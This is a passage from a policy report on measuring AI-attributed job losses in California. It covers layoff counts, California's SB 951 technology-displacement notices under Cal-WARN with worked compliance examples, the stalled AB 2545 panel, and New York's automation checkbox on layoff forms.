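The 2026 total in the table is calculated from AI's 21% share. That share more than quadrupled partly because employers announced about 40% fewer cuts overall. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI would have been about 12% of it. The number of cuts attributed to AI is a better measure of the change, and it grew 2.6-fold.

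The count is also uneven from month to month. The Assembly committee reports 54,836 AI-attributed cuts for all of 2025, only 142 more than the total through November, so employers attributed very few cuts to AI that December. In November 2026, employers cited AI again after three months that Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, called quiet. They announced more than 75,000 cuts for all reasons that month, 6% more than in November 2025.

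Challenger told Newsweek that companies now citing AI included "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies". A year earlier, he had said in Bloomberg's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025) that some industries were correcting after pandemic hiring. That explanation applies mainly to technology layoffs, so it will become much less convincing if insurers and manufacturers keep blaming AI through 2027.

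The count records what employers announce and cannot establish why jobs were cut, so it doesn't support the Assembly committee's statement that AI "was responsible for" the 2025 layoffs. It also includes planned cuts, some of which may never happen, and omits companies that shrink without an announcement.

### Why companies might exaggerate or hide AI's role

A chief executive who blames AI for layoffs can present them as modernization. Other explanations, such as falling sales or having hired too many people in 2021, make management look worse. Companies that sell AI products have another motive, because cutting their own staff can advertise those products. Others may be cutting payroll to pay for AI equipment. Those layoffs would be "because of AI," but most readers would wrongly take that to mean AI had replaced the workers.

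Employers have less reason to attribute layoffs to AI when they are addressing a regulator or a union. Admitting that software replaced people can bring bad publicity, harder bargaining or questions from lawmakers. In the year after New York added an AI question to its layoff notices, no employer cited AI in one, according to Giella. AI is unlikely to have caused a fifth of announced cuts nationally and none in New York, so at least one of the two records must be badly wrong.

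Some managers won't know whether AI caused a layoff. If an insurer introduces an AI claims system, loses customers and then closes a department, its managers may sincerely disagree about the cause. Hiring freezes are even harder to attribute, because no one has to explain them on any particular day.

### Evidence on Californians

The payroll and household studies cover the whole country. In California, the overall job market looks healthy. The state's unemployment rate fell to 5.0% in October 2026, its 11th straight monthly decline, according to Newsroom America's *California Added 148,700 Jobs in 2026 as Unemployment Fell* (2026), which reproduces figures from the governor's office. That month, the information sector gained 1,900 jobs and professional and business services gained 11,600. The California Policy Lab saw its early signs of trouble in roughly these industries.

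This is weak evidence that exposed workers are safe. Professional and business services includes janitors, security guards and temporary staff as well as lawyers and programmers. Beacon Economics' *California Adds Jobs And Workers In Latest Data*, a commentary on the October figures, reports that the state's jobs grew 1.0% over the year, compared with 0.6% nationally, but attributes the growth mainly to lower-paying industries. Health care led the October gains. Total employment can rise because a state is adding care workers, even while its junior office jobs disappear.

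National counts of job cuts help explain why the tracker shows no statewide surge. California has 11.5% of the US population, and the same share of the cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026 would be about 1,500 a month. If 58% of those workers filed for benefits, as at the six companies the lab studied, they would add fewer than 900 claims to the 49,800 from highly exposed occupations in October, an increase of less than 2%. Doubling California's share to allow for its many technology companies gives about 3.5%, which would still be hard to see in one month's data. Employers could therefore have correctly attributed all 142,393 cuts to AI without the tracker showing a surge.

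There is less evidence on whether AI affects some groups of workers more than others. The payroll study's main result is about age. For sex and race in California, the best evidence is still the lab's finding of no large differences in unemployment claims, which can't rule out a difference among freelancers and new graduates.

Creative workers are a particular concern in California. The Assembly committee cites an estimate by Otis College, an art school in Los Angeles, that the state's creative economy employs more than 760,000 people. The committee says few studies have assessed what AI will do to their jobs and incomes. Many creative workers are freelancers, whose losses would not appear in ADP's payroll records or unemployment claims. The findings from freelance platforms suggest that writers may already have lost income.

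### The 90-day research review

Paragraph 1 of the order requires the Labor Agency, GO-Biz and the Department of Finance to produce a research review, which was due on August 19. The agencies were to include best practices on early economic warning signals "to the extent practicable" and had to consult academic and relevant industry partners. The Senate labor committee's summary also lists labor experts, but paragraph 1 doesn't mention them.

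The three agencies do not appear to have released the review by early December 2026, so its findings, its advice on warning signs, and whether the agencies delivered it on time are unknown. The Office of the Governor of California (2026) described the California Policy Lab's June report as a response to the order, and the governor may regard it as meeting part of paragraph 1. The report examines claims data in depth, but it is a poor substitute for a review of the whole field because other research could fill gaps in those data.

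Based on published research, the best candidate for a warning signal is employment of people in their early twenties in AI-exposed occupations, compared with others their age. A gap appeared in this comparison while broader measures showed nothing unusual. ADP and Stanford University researchers already update the comparison every month on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, but only for the United States as a whole.

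California would struggle to produce its own version from state records. Employers report each worker's pay to EDD every quarter, but those reports don't list occupations. So EDD could see that a company employed fewer people, but not whether it had lost programmers or cleaners.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has begun grouping occupations by their relative exposure to AI. In the California Employment Development Department's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, director Nancy Farias said the department was working to combine California employment data with measures like these. A shared classification would make results from different datasets easier to compare, but it would not supply the missing occupations.

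### EDD's summary of business feedback

Paragraph 6 requires EDD's California Labor Market Review, a regular report on the state's job market, to include a summary of "feedback from businesses" about technology and staffing twice a year through 2027. EDD does not appear to have published such a summary by early December 2026. The order sets no date for the first one, so EDD is not clearly late, although a strict reading of "twice per year" would require two before the end of December.

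Newsom left the method almost entirely to EDD, including how many businesses to ask, how to choose them and what to ask. No company has to answer. EDD could satisfy paragraph 6 by summarizing conversations with a few willing employers. Those would probably be companies with good results from AI to report, and EDD would learn little about other employers from their answers.

A proper survey would be much more useful. EDD collects payroll taxes, so it could draw a random sample from its list of California employers. It could then ask the same businesses every six months about specific decisions, such as how many junior posts they left unfilled and which tasks software now does. Employers would have less room to give a flattering explanation than if they were asked whether AI "drove" a decision. Keeping individual answers confidential would remove some of the incentive to impress investors.

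The summaries could also cover hiring freezes, the biggest gap in the tracker. But because there would be only two a year, they would be more useful for explaining changes already visible in other data than for warning of new ones.

### AB 2545 and the panel that California didn't get

Assembly Member Schiavo's bill, AB 2545, proposed a more systematic way to address the missing data. It would have created a temporary advisory panel within EDD to determine what the state needs to know about AI and jobs, what data federal, state and local agencies already collect, and where the gaps are.

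The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 2545* (2026), provides for 14 members by March 1, 2027. Three would have come from labor organizations, two from University of California labor centers and two from AI developers. The other seats would have gone to nonprofit organizations, private employers and local government. Members would have served without pay and reported their policy recommendations and an inventory of data to the Legislature by January 1, 2028.

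The panel would have had to post its report online, but the three agencies don't have to post their research review. The panel's deadline fell a year after the end of Newsom's term, but his successor could not have cancelled its work as easily as an instruction in an executive order.

The bill met little resistance at first. It cleared its two Assembly policy committees 7–0 and 15–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2545* (2026), and passed the Assembly. The California Federation of Labor Unions supported it, and the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement had received no arguments against it by its June 17 hearing. Legislators added a seat on the panel for local governments after they asked for one. As the committee had suggested, legislators also added effects on demographic groups and on state revenue to the panel's questions.

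The committee observed that the order might already capture some of the information. This objection partly applies to the review of academic research, which the agencies should have finished 16 months before the panel reported. It applies less to the data inventory, because the order does not direct any agency to identify what data the state fails to collect.

On August 13, a Senate committee held AB 2545 "under submission", meaning it did not send the bill on for a vote. The bill died when the session ended. Supporters of the panel would need to introduce a new bill in the 2027–28 session.

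## Writing a layoff notice when AI is a cause

A month after AB 2545 failed, Newsom signed SB 951 (chapter 860 of the 2026 statutes), which will produce some of the missing data. It requires employers to disclose in their Cal-WARN notices when AI or other automation took over the jobs they are cutting. This requirement doesn't apply to employers that don't have to give a Cal-WARN notice, even if software replaced everyone they laid off.

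Anyone looking up SB 951 can easily find the wrong rules. The summary at the top of the bill's page on GovBuddy, a bill-tracking site, is marked as verified on October 2, 2026, but it describes an abandoned draft. That draft had a 90-day notice period, a threshold of 25 workers and a right for displaced workers to bid first on other jobs at the company. None of these is in the chaptered text, which appears further down the same page. *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, an alert from the employment law firm Littler, confirms that Cal-WARN's coverage thresholds, 60-day period and penalties are unchanged.

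### Whether the employer owes a notice

Cal-WARN applies to a "covered establishment", meaning an industrial or commercial facility, or part of one, that has employed 75 or more people within the past 12 months. A site that had 90 employees in January and has 60 in October is still covered. Fisher Phillips' *Workforce Reductions in California* explains that Cal-WARN counts employees at each site, whereas the federal WARN Act generally counts them across the whole business. A company with six California offices of 50 employees each would have no covered establishment.

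Part-time employees count toward the 75-person threshold. The side-by-side chart in the California Employment Development Department's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN)* counts only people who have worked at least six of the previous 12 months. The Labor Code is less clear, because it applies the six-month rule to an "employee" but sets the site threshold at 75 "persons". Read literally, it could cover a site with 70 established employees and 10 recent hires, so an employer close to the threshold is safer counting everyone.

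Freelancers don't count, although an earlier draft of SB 951 would have included them. The California Employment Development Department's *FAQs WARN* assigns people without a regular workplace to the location they are based at, get their work from or report to. Its examples are railroad workers, bus drivers and salespeople, but the same approach probably applies to remote office workers, many of whom have jobs exposed to AI.

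At a covered site, three events require notice:

- **Mass layoff:** the employer lays off 50 or more employees within any 30-day period.
- **Closure:** the employer stops all or substantially all operations at the site. The Labor Code calls this a "termination".
- **Relocation:** the employer moves all or substantially all operations 100 miles or more away.

The notice requirement for closures and relocations has no minimum number of job losses. For a mass layoff, the employer counts only separations "for lack of funds or lack of work", which excludes resignations and dismissals for misconduct. A call handler laid off because a chatbot now takes the calls presumably counts, though the definition doesn't mention automation. Separate provisions require notice when an employer moves a call center to another country. An employer that fails to give that notice loses access to state grants and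 state-guaranteed loans for five years, and to tax credits for five tax years.

The exceptions are narrow. An employer owes no notice if a physical calamity or an act of war made the layoffs necessary. Cal-WARN also excludes seasonal workers and people hired for a single project in broadcasting, film, construction, drilling, logging or mining, provided they knew the job was temporary. An animation studio that hires artists for one film can therefore let them go at the end without notice, even if it plans to use AI for the next film. An employer that was seeking capital or new business may also be excused from giving notice of a closure or relocation if the state's Department of Industrial Relations agrees that the notice would have prevented it from getting that capital or business. This last exception does not cover mass layoffs.

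Federal law has an exception for unforeseeable business circumstances, but EDD lists none for Cal-WARN. A company still owes 60 days' notice under Cal-WARN even if it unexpectedly loses its largest customer or discovers that a newly released AI model can do a department's work.

### Who receives it, and when

At least 60 days before the layoffs take effect, the employer must give written notice to the affected employees, EDD, the local workforce board, and the chief elected official of each city and county where the layoffs occur. If an elected board governs the county, the county's notice goes to the board's chair.

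According to the California Employment Development Department (EDD), recipients must have the notice by the 60-day deadline, so mailing it on the deadline is too late. The employer can send employees' notices by first-class mail, deliver them in person or put them in pay envelopes, but a preprinted slip regularly included with paychecks isn't acceptable. EDD accepts its copy by email. It tells employers that can't give 60 days' notice to file anyway and explain why, though an explanation doesn't remove liability unless an exception applies.

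### What every notice must contain

Cal-WARN requires a layoff notice to include what a federal WARN notice must contain. SB 617, which Newsom signed on October 1, 2025, added further requirements for notices issued from January 1, 2026.

| Source of the requirement | Contents |
|---|---|
| Federal WARN Act | Name and address of the site, and a company contact |
| Federal WARN Act | Whether the job losses are permanent, and whether the whole site will close |
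| Federal WARN Act | Date of the first job losses and the schedule for the rest |
| Federal WARN Act | Affected job titles and the number of people in each |
| Federal WARN Act | Any union's name, address and chief officer, and whether senior employees can take the jobs of junior ones ("bumping rights") |
| SB 617 | Whether the employer will coordinate services through the local workforce board, through another organization or not at all |
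| SB 617 | The board's email address and phone number, and a set description of its services |
| SB 617 | A description of CalFresh, the state's food assistance program, with its helpline and a link |
| SB 617 | A working email address and phone number for the employer |

The services are mainly "rapid response" sessions, in which local staff explain unemployment benefits and help people look for work. An employer that chooses to coordinate them must arrange them within 30 days of the notice. The California Employment Development Department's *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2026) says coordination must "occur" within those 30 days, which is slightly stricter than the Labor Code's "arrange". Holding the first session within the 30 days would satisfy both.

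Heller and Wilger point out in *California Expands State WARN Act Obligations* that arranging services in advance could force a company to reveal its layoff plans to the local workforce board before it is ready. They suggest the company could instead state in the notice that it has no current plans to coordinate services, then approach the board after sending it. They also note that SB 617 doesn't specify whether every recipient needs the new material. Some of it, such as the CalFresh helpline, is of little use to a mayor, but they advise including everything in every copy until someone clarifies the rule.

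The Labor Code gives exact wording for the description of the board's services, but EDD's checklist paraphrases it. The Labor Code's description begins by explaining that boards and their partners "help laid off workers find new jobs", while EDD's version says they "help people who lost their jobs find new ones". Employers should copy the Labor Code's wording, not EDD's.

### The added disclosures for AI and automation

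SB 951 applies when AI or "other automated technology" that replaces or automates jobs caused the mass layoff, closure or relocation "in whole or in substantial part". The notice then becomes a technology displacement notice, and the employer must add four things:

1. The statement "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top.
2. The number, occupation and work location of the layoffs that are substantially due to AI or other automation.
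3. The job functions of those workers that the technology will automate.
4. The specific category or type of technology.

An employer can't avoid the disclosures by arguing that its software isn't AI. SB 951 defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and it also covers "other automated technology", which it doesn't define. That term could include warehouse robots, self-checkout machines and old-fashioned phone menus. The Governor of California described the rule as covering layoffs "caused by an AI system". That description leaves out layoffs caused by other automation and layoffs with several causes.

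The employer doesn't have to name the product or its maker, which the June draft would have required. A description like "generative AI chatbot for customer support" is probably specific enough, but "software" is probably too vague.

### Example: a chatbot in a service center

Suppose a company's only site is a customer service center with 120 full-time employees, all of whom have worked there for more than a year. It plans to lay off 55 of them on Monday, April 5, 2027. A chatbot will take over the work of 40, and the other 15 served a retail client that has left.

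The company owes a Cal-WARN notice because the site has more than 75 employees and the company is laying off more than 50 at once. All recipients must have the notice by Thursday, February 4, so the company should mail letters to employees several days earlier.

AI accounts for 40 of the 55 layoffs (73%), which is a substantial part on any reasonable reading, so the company should put the technology displacement statement at the top of the notice. Further down, it could list the 40 customer service representatives at the center's address, name their automated functions (answering billing questions, tracking orders and resetting passwords), and identify the technology as a generative AI chatbot. The federal elements would cover all 55 people.

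The 15 employees who worked for the retail client would also receive a notice with the technology label, because SB 951 attaches the label to the notice for the whole layoff. The company could prevent confusion by adding a sentence about the lost client, which SB 951 does not forbid.

If the company laid off only 45 people, it would not have to give a Cal-WARN notice or an AI disclosure, even if the chatbot had replaced all 45.

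### What a missing notice costs

An employer that fails to give the required notice owes each employee back pay for every day of the violation, up to 60 days or half the number of days the person worked there, whichever is shorter. The half-of-days-worked limit should rarely matter, since an employee under Cal-WARN has worked for at least six months. The rate is the employee's final pay rate or three-year average, whichever is higher. The employer also owes any medical expenses that its benefit plan would have covered.

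If the 55 people in the example earned $1,000 a week and received no notice, 60 calendar days of back pay would come to about $8,600 each, or $471,000 in total. If notice came 20 days late, the total would be about $157,000.

The civil penalty is small by comparison, at no more than $500 a day, or $30,000 for 60 days. An employer avoids it by paying employees what it owes them within three weeks of ordering the layoffs, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). A company can therefore, in effect, pay its workers for the 60 days instead of giving notice, in which case California gets neither the warning nor the information about AI.

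Employees, their representatives and local governments can sue, and a court can award attorney's fees to plaintiffs who win. The Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces wage laws, can examine an employer's records and investigate violations.

It's much less clear what happens to an employer that sends its notice on time but leaves out the AI disclosures. LegiScan's *CA SB951* (2026) shows that the Legislature amended Cal-WARN's sections on definitions and notices and added one on a hiring report, but didn't change the sections on back pay or the civil penalty. The penalty section refers to the duty to notify EDD and local officials, and the AI disclosures are in a different subdivision. A worker could argue that a notice without the disclosures doesn't meet the law's requirements. The employer would reply that the worker still had the full 60 days to prepare, and that back pay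 compensates for losing that time.

The employer would have the better argument on back pay, at least if the rest of the notice was complete. Enforcement of the notice requirements by the Labor Commissioner looks more promising, but the commissioner would have to find out that AI was involved.

### Example: 90 layoffs and no state notice

Suppose a software company has 240 full-time employees at one California site. It lays off 45 on April 5, 2027 and another 45 on May 17, because AI coding tools have taken over their work. The two rounds are 42 days apart, so no 30-day period contains more than 45 layoffs, and the company owes no Cal-WARN notice for either round.

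If the second round had come on May 3, both rounds would have fallen within 30 days, and all 90 layoffs would have counted together. Making smaller, more frequent cuts doesn't necessarily avoid the notice requirement. A company that laid off 10 people every Friday for nine weeks would have to give notice, because five Fridays fit within 30 days and bring the count to 50.

The company might still owe notice under the federal WARN Act, which also requires 60 days but has different thresholds.

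| | Cal-WARN | Federal WARN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A site with 75 or more full-time and part-time employees | A business with 100 or more full-time employees |
| Layoff | 50 or more employees at the site within 30 days | 50 to 499 full-time employees at the site within 30 days, if they are at least 33% of its full-time staff, or 500 or more regardless of share |
| Closure | Any number of employees | 50 or more employees within 30 days |
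| Separate rounds of layoffs | Combined only within 30 days | Can be combined within 90 days |

A business can also meet the federal size test by having 100 or more workers, including part-timers, who together work at least 4,000 hours a week, according to the California Legislature's *SB 951 (Reyes)*, an April analysis for the Senate labor committee.

Under the federal 90-day rule, an employer must combine layoff rounds at the same site that are each too small to require notice. If the total passes the threshold, the employer must give notice for all of them unless it proves that the rounds had separate and distinct causes and weren't an attempt to evade the law. The software company's two rounds total 90 people, or 37.5% of its staff, so it owes federal notice. It would struggle to prove separate causes if the same AI tools caused both rounds.

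EDD would receive a copy of that federal notice, but without the AI disclosures. SB 951 requires them for a "mass layoff", which Cal-WARN defines as a layoff of 50 employees within 30 days. The company could therefore comply with both laws without telling the state that AI had replaced 90 people.

At a site with 300 employees, the same 90 layoffs would be only 30% of the staff, and the company would owe no notice under either law. In the first example, if the service center had 200 employees instead of 120, its 55 layoffs would be 27.5% of the staff, and it would owe notice under state law but not federal law.

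The tracker misses attrition and reduced hiring. Burns points out in *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?* (2026) that these may not trigger Cal-WARN either.

### How much is a "substantial part"?

SB 951 doesn't define "substantial part", so employers have to decide how large a cause must be to count. The June draft covered only layoffs that AI or automation had caused "in whole". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association opposed to the bill, objected that this was "nearly impossible to establish", because businesses usually have several reasons for cutting staff. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed and proposed the broader wording. That was a clear improvement, since under the June draft almost any employer could have pointed to a second cause and left AI out of the notice.

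SB 951 is difficult to apply partly because it uses the test twice. The employer must first decide whether AI was a substantial cause of the layoff as a whole, and then count the jobs that were "substantially due" to it. If a company lays off 200 people and a chatbot replaced 10 of them, those 10 layoffs are clearly due to AI, but 5% may not be a substantial part of the whole. The company could reasonably leave off the label, and then it wouldn't have to report the 10 either.

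Indirect losses are also hard to classify. Suppose the service center also laid off four supervisors because they had no team left to manage. They lost their jobs because of the chatbot, but it doesn't do their work, so the company would have no automated functions to list for them. Or suppose AI lets 10 analysts do the work of 15. AI hasn't fully automated any one position, but five people have lost their jobs because of it. The words "replacing or automating employment positions" could be read to include or exclude such losses. Counting the five analysts fits the purpose of SB 951 better, because AI often reduces employment this way.

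Layoffs that pay for AI are easier to label. According to the committee, Oracle laid off about 30,000 people in March 2026 to fund AI infrastructure. A layoff like this wouldn't need the AI label if nothing automated the workers' jobs.

Block is a harder case. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would cut about 40% of its staff. He wrote that the business was strong and that "intelligence tools", together with smaller teams, had made a new way of working possible. He didn't claim that the tools had taken over particular jobs. But a company that made such a statement after SB 951 took effect, and left the label off its notice, would find the omission hard to justify.

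A sensible test would be whether the company would have made roughly the same cuts at roughly the same time without the technology. If so, AI was probably not a substantial cause. Budget documents and the business case for buying the software should help answer this question. Burns advises employers to identify the AI systems that influence their workforce planning and to keep records that could support a notice. The most useful record would show who or what performs each task after the layoffs.

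The state could reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance, but SB 951 doesn't direct any agency to do so. The June draft expressly allowed the Labor Commissioner and EDD to adopt regulations, but the final text omits that provision. Employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without specific guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Employers that write careful notices will apply their own definitions, at least at first.

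### When the disclosures become mandatory

The AI disclosures take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for a California law signed the previous year, because the chaptered text has no urgency clause and sets no other date. The California Legislature's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026), a Senate fiscal analysis from May, used the same date. EDD had warned that the computer changes needed for an earlier draft might make January 1 "operationally infeasible", but the Legislature didn't add a delay.

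Giella reported in Newsweek that SB 951 would not take effect until July 2027. She may have confused it with SB 947, the law on automated firing that Newsom signed the same day. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) gives that law's effective date as July 1, 2027. In late November, EDD's WARN questions page still had no guidance on SB 951. An employer that waited until July 2027 to comply could send defective notices for six months.

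SB 617's new requirements applied to notices issued on or after the date it took effect. If SB 951 works the same way, an employer that gives exactly 60 days' notice on January 1, 2027 could lay workers off on March 2. Employers planning layoffs in January or February should already have sent their notices, or be about to send them, before the disclosures become mandatory.

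## Turning layoff notices into an early warning

The Labor Agency had until November 17 to recommend how Cal-WARN could provide "early warning data" on industry trends, but it does not appear to have published its recommendations by early December 2026.

Layoff notices can warn the state early only if they reach EDD before losses spread, come from the employers where AI's effects begin, and give the true cause. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Legislators tried most of the ways to meet these conditions while amending SB 951, so the bill's drafts show what each would have involved and who resisted it.

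### How SB 951 changed

State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced SB 951 on February 2, 2026, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. By its first hearing in April, the bill proposed a separate law covering public and private employers of any size. It would have given workers 90 days' notice when AI or other automation was the main cause of their job losses. At employers with more than 100 workers, it would also have given them the right to bid first on other jobs.

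| Version | Notice period | Layoffs covered | AI or automation's part | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March and April | 90 days | 25 workers or 25% of staff, whichever is less | Whole or primary cause | Senate committees 3–1, 7–2 and 5–2 |
| May 14 | 60 days | 25 workers within 30 days | Whole cause | Senate 28–9; Assembly labor committee 5–0 |
| June 22 | 60 days | 50 workers within 30 days | Whole cause | Assembly privacy committee 11–2 |
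| July 2 | 60 days | Those that already need a Cal-WARN notice | Whole or substantial cause | Assembly Appropriations Committee 10–3 |
| August 21 (final) | 60 days | Those that already need a Cal-WARN notice | Whole or substantial cause | Assembly 56–15; Senate 29–10 |

The last two votes took place on August 31. (LegiScan gives the Senate's as 29–10 in its history of the bill and 30–10 in its list of roll calls.)

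According to the Senate labor committee, a coalition of employers led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked in April for a 60-day notice period, Cal-WARN's threshold of 75 employees, notice contents similar to Cal-WARN's, and no coverage of contractors. By July, the bill met all of these requests for the layoff notice, but the coalition still opposed it.

Legislators dropped the right of first bid in July, when they moved the notice into Cal-WARN. Public employers had objected that the right would conflict with civil service rules on examinations, seniority and rehiring lists. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group complained to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that employers would owe more to workers displaced by AI than to workers laid off in equally large numbers for economic reasons.

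Dropping the right took a real benefit from some workers, but it probably made honest notices more likely. An employer could have escaped the duty by naming a cause other than AI, and few outsiders could have proved it wrong. If the state wants accurate information about AI, it should burden the employers who provide it as little as possible.

The unions presented the bill mainly as a way to collect data, calling it "a small, but crucial first step". The employers' coalition replied that the tracker already collected the same data automatically. That argument is weak because the tracker doesn't record why anyone lost a job.

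The coalition also argued that legislators should wait for the Labor Agency's review of Cal-WARN. This was reasonable in May, but the recommendations go to the governor, and the order does not guarantee that the Legislature will see them.

### How early, and from whom

A longer notice period is the most obvious way to get an earlier warning. New York requires 90 days. In 2023, Newsom vetoed AB 1356, which would have raised California's period from 60 days to 90, so there was reason to expect opposition to the longer notice period in the first draft of SB 951.

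Extending the notice period from 60 to 90 days would have added less than it seems, because Cal-WARN notices already arrive much sooner than claims data. If a wave of AI layoffs began on October 1, 2026, employers that complied with Cal-WARN would have notified EDD by August 2. The tracker wouldn't fully reflect the layoffs until January 14, 2027, 165 days after August 2. A 90-day period would extend that lead by 30 days. The bigger problem is the number of job losses that never produce a notice.

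The 25% test in the March draft would have required an accounting practice with 12 employees to give 90 days' notice before replacing three bookkeepers with software. The Senate labor committee saw a case for covering every employer, since businesses of all sizes can use AI, but questioned whether small ones had the staff to comply. Legislators removed the test in May because it covered small businesses, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

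The remaining threshold of 25 workers would still have required notice for many more layoffs than Cal-WARN does. For example, an employer that lays off 45 workers and then another 45 six weeks later doesn't have to give notice under Cal-WARN, but would have had to give it for each round under the May draft.

Legislators required the waiting period and the report to the state together, but they could have separated them. A small employer could file a short online report when it lays off five or ten people because of AI, without delaying the layoffs by two months. EDD would get the data, and the employer's main burden would be filling in a form.

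The March draft counted positions eliminated over any 12-month period, which might have included jobs a company cut by not replacing people who left. The employers' coalition objected that the draft could apply even if every affected worker moved to another job and nobody was laid off. That is a good objection to a 90-day notice, because nobody in that situation needs time to look for work, but the state would still want to be told that the jobs were disappearing. The May draft covered only eliminated positions that resulted in layoffs.

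Another 2026 bill, SB 1054, proposed instead to add each employee's occupation and hours to the wage reports that employers send EDD. State records would then show when an accounts department shrank, without anyone having to explain why. However, EDD's administrative costs would probably reach at least the low tens of millions of dollars, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1054* (2026).

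Early drafts of SB 951 counted independent contractors who had worked for an employer for at least six of the previous 12 months. Local governments feared owing them back pay if a notice was late. Moving the layoff notice into Cal-WARN excluded contractors. That makes the notices less useful as an early warning, because freelance writers and translators were among the first to lose work after ChatGPT's release. But the six-month rule would already have excluded freelancers who do short jobs for many clients.

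Most drafts of the law covered the state government, cities, counties and public universities, but the final version doesn't. A separate bill to bring public agencies under Cal-WARN, AB 2530, stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, according to the Assembly labor committee. A county that replaced its call center with a chatbot would therefore owe no technology displacement notice.

### When a company stops hiring

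The most original part of SB 951 would have required employers to notify EDD of a "technological cessation in hiring", meaning that they had permanently stopped hiring for an occupation or position because of AI or other automation. The notice would have included the number of positions occupied in the previous quarter that the employer had decided not to fill, the tasks involved, the type of technology, and any new jobs created as a result.

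No existing data source in California provides this kind of early warning. With one, if an insurer decided to permanently stop hiring junior claims processors, EDD would learn of the decision while the current processors were still at work.

The definition had a serious flaw, though, because it left out reductions in hiring. The February version had included them, but the March amendments left only a complete and permanent stop. An insurer that cut its hiring of processors from 20 a year to two would have had nothing to report. The best evidence of harm to young workers, the 19% gap in the payroll data, concerns lower employment rather than occupations that have stopped hiring newcomers altogether, so the notice would probably have missed much of that decline.

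A notice requirement for hiring freezes would also have been hard to enforce. A freeze may begin as a pause that nobody ends, so it may lack the date and list of names that a layoff has. The Assembly labor committee recommended setting a minimum number of positions, but legislators never did. In July they extended the requirement to employers of any size, then limited it on August 13 to those with at least 75 workers. An employer that failed to file would have faced a penalty of up to $500 a day.

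The Labor Commissioner's office expected enforcement to cost about $1.5 million in the first year and $1.4 million a year after that, with the hiring notice creating more work than the layoff notice. According to the August floor analyses, the office planned to hire AI experts for lengthy investigations into whether employers had stopped hiring without reporting it. The University of California expected significant costs for a system to track and review its staffing decisions.

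On August 20, the Rural County Representatives of California, an association of county governments, was still asking in its *Bill of the Week* (2026) for public agencies to be exempt. The next day, legislators removed the hiring notice for everyone.

In its place, EDD must send the Legislature a report by January 1, 2028 on how AI affects hiring, by industry and occupation, for the state and its regions. The report must include "one or more" of four things:

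- recommendations for a public notice when employers stop hiring because of AI, including its timing, its contents and how to keep it accurate
- trends in hiring demand, according to how exposed industries or occupations are to AI
- how businesses use AI and how that changes their hiring
- a summary of existing research

Because of the words "one or more", EDD could comply with a literature review and never say whether California should have a hiring notice. That would be a missed opportunity, because EDD could use its twice-yearly business feedback to find out which questions about unfilled positions employers can answer.

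If legislators wait for the report before acting, they won't get the data for a long time. A bill passed in 2028 would normally take effect on January 1, 2029, more than six years after ChatGPT's release.

### New York's empty checkbox

New York has already tried asking employers about automation. In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's Department of Labor to collect more information from employers filing layoff notices, according to the National Law Review. Since March 2025, the department has used its online form to ask whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box has to identify the technology. The department made this change by revising its form, though some news outlets described it as a new law.

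New York also requires notice for some smaller layoffs. A layoff of 25 full-time employees can require notice if they make up at least a third of the site's staff, according to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025).

By February 2026, more than 160 companies had filed layoff notices and none had cited automation, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). The companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all talked publicly about adopting AI tools.

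The Silicon Valley Leadership Group used New York's experience to argue that AI is almost never the only cause of a layoff. But New York asked employers whether technology had contributed, not whether it was the only cause, and no employer said yes. For SB 951, this suggests that replacing "in whole" with "in substantial part" won't by itself persuade employers to disclose more.

The empty checkbox could mean that AI wasn't causing layoffs in New York, or that it was and employers didn't say so. As a rough calculation, suppose AI had contributed to layoffs at 5% of the companies, close to the share of announced job cuts nationally that employers attributed to AI in 2025. If every company answered honestly, the chance that none of 160 companies would check the box would be about 1 in 3,700. If AI had contributed at only 1% of the companies, the chance would be about 20%.

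The answers are therefore plausibly honest only if AI contributed to very few of these layoffs. That is possible, because a handful of very large layoffs could account for most of the cuts blamed on AI nationally, and many managers admit to exaggerating AI's role. The research that finds no economy-wide job losses from AI is also consistent with this explanation.

Amazon's layoffs show how a company could leave the box blank without lying. The unions behind SB 951 listed Amazon among companies that announced AI-related job cuts in 2025. When Amazon announced 16,000 more cuts in January 2026, it said it needed to make decisions faster. If it cut managers for that reason, and AI made some of them easier to spare, its lawyers could defend either checking the box or leaving it blank.

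Even so, underreporting is the more likely explanation for a count of zero. The question was broad, and the employers included banks and technology companies that were adopting AI. Ticking the box could bring bad publicity, and anyone who left it blank was unlikely to be checked. The number of unreported AI layoffs could still be small. AI may have contributed to a few of the 160 and had most of its effect through reduced hiring, which the form doesn't cover.

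California's notices will be a better test in 2027, because employers will have to list automated job functions instead of ticking a box. If companies tell investors that AI allowed them to cut staff but list no automated functions in their notices to EDD for the same layoffs, that will be strong evidence of underreporting.

Early drafts of SB 951 would have made that comparison easier to act on by letting anyone report an employer to the Labor Commissioner, provided they had documents such as executives' public statements, shareholder reports or SEC filings. The employers' coalition warned that any speculative news story would lead to a claim. The document requirement largely addressed that objection, but the provision was gone by the end of June. The commissioner's staff can still read company filings.

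### Penalties, publication and cost

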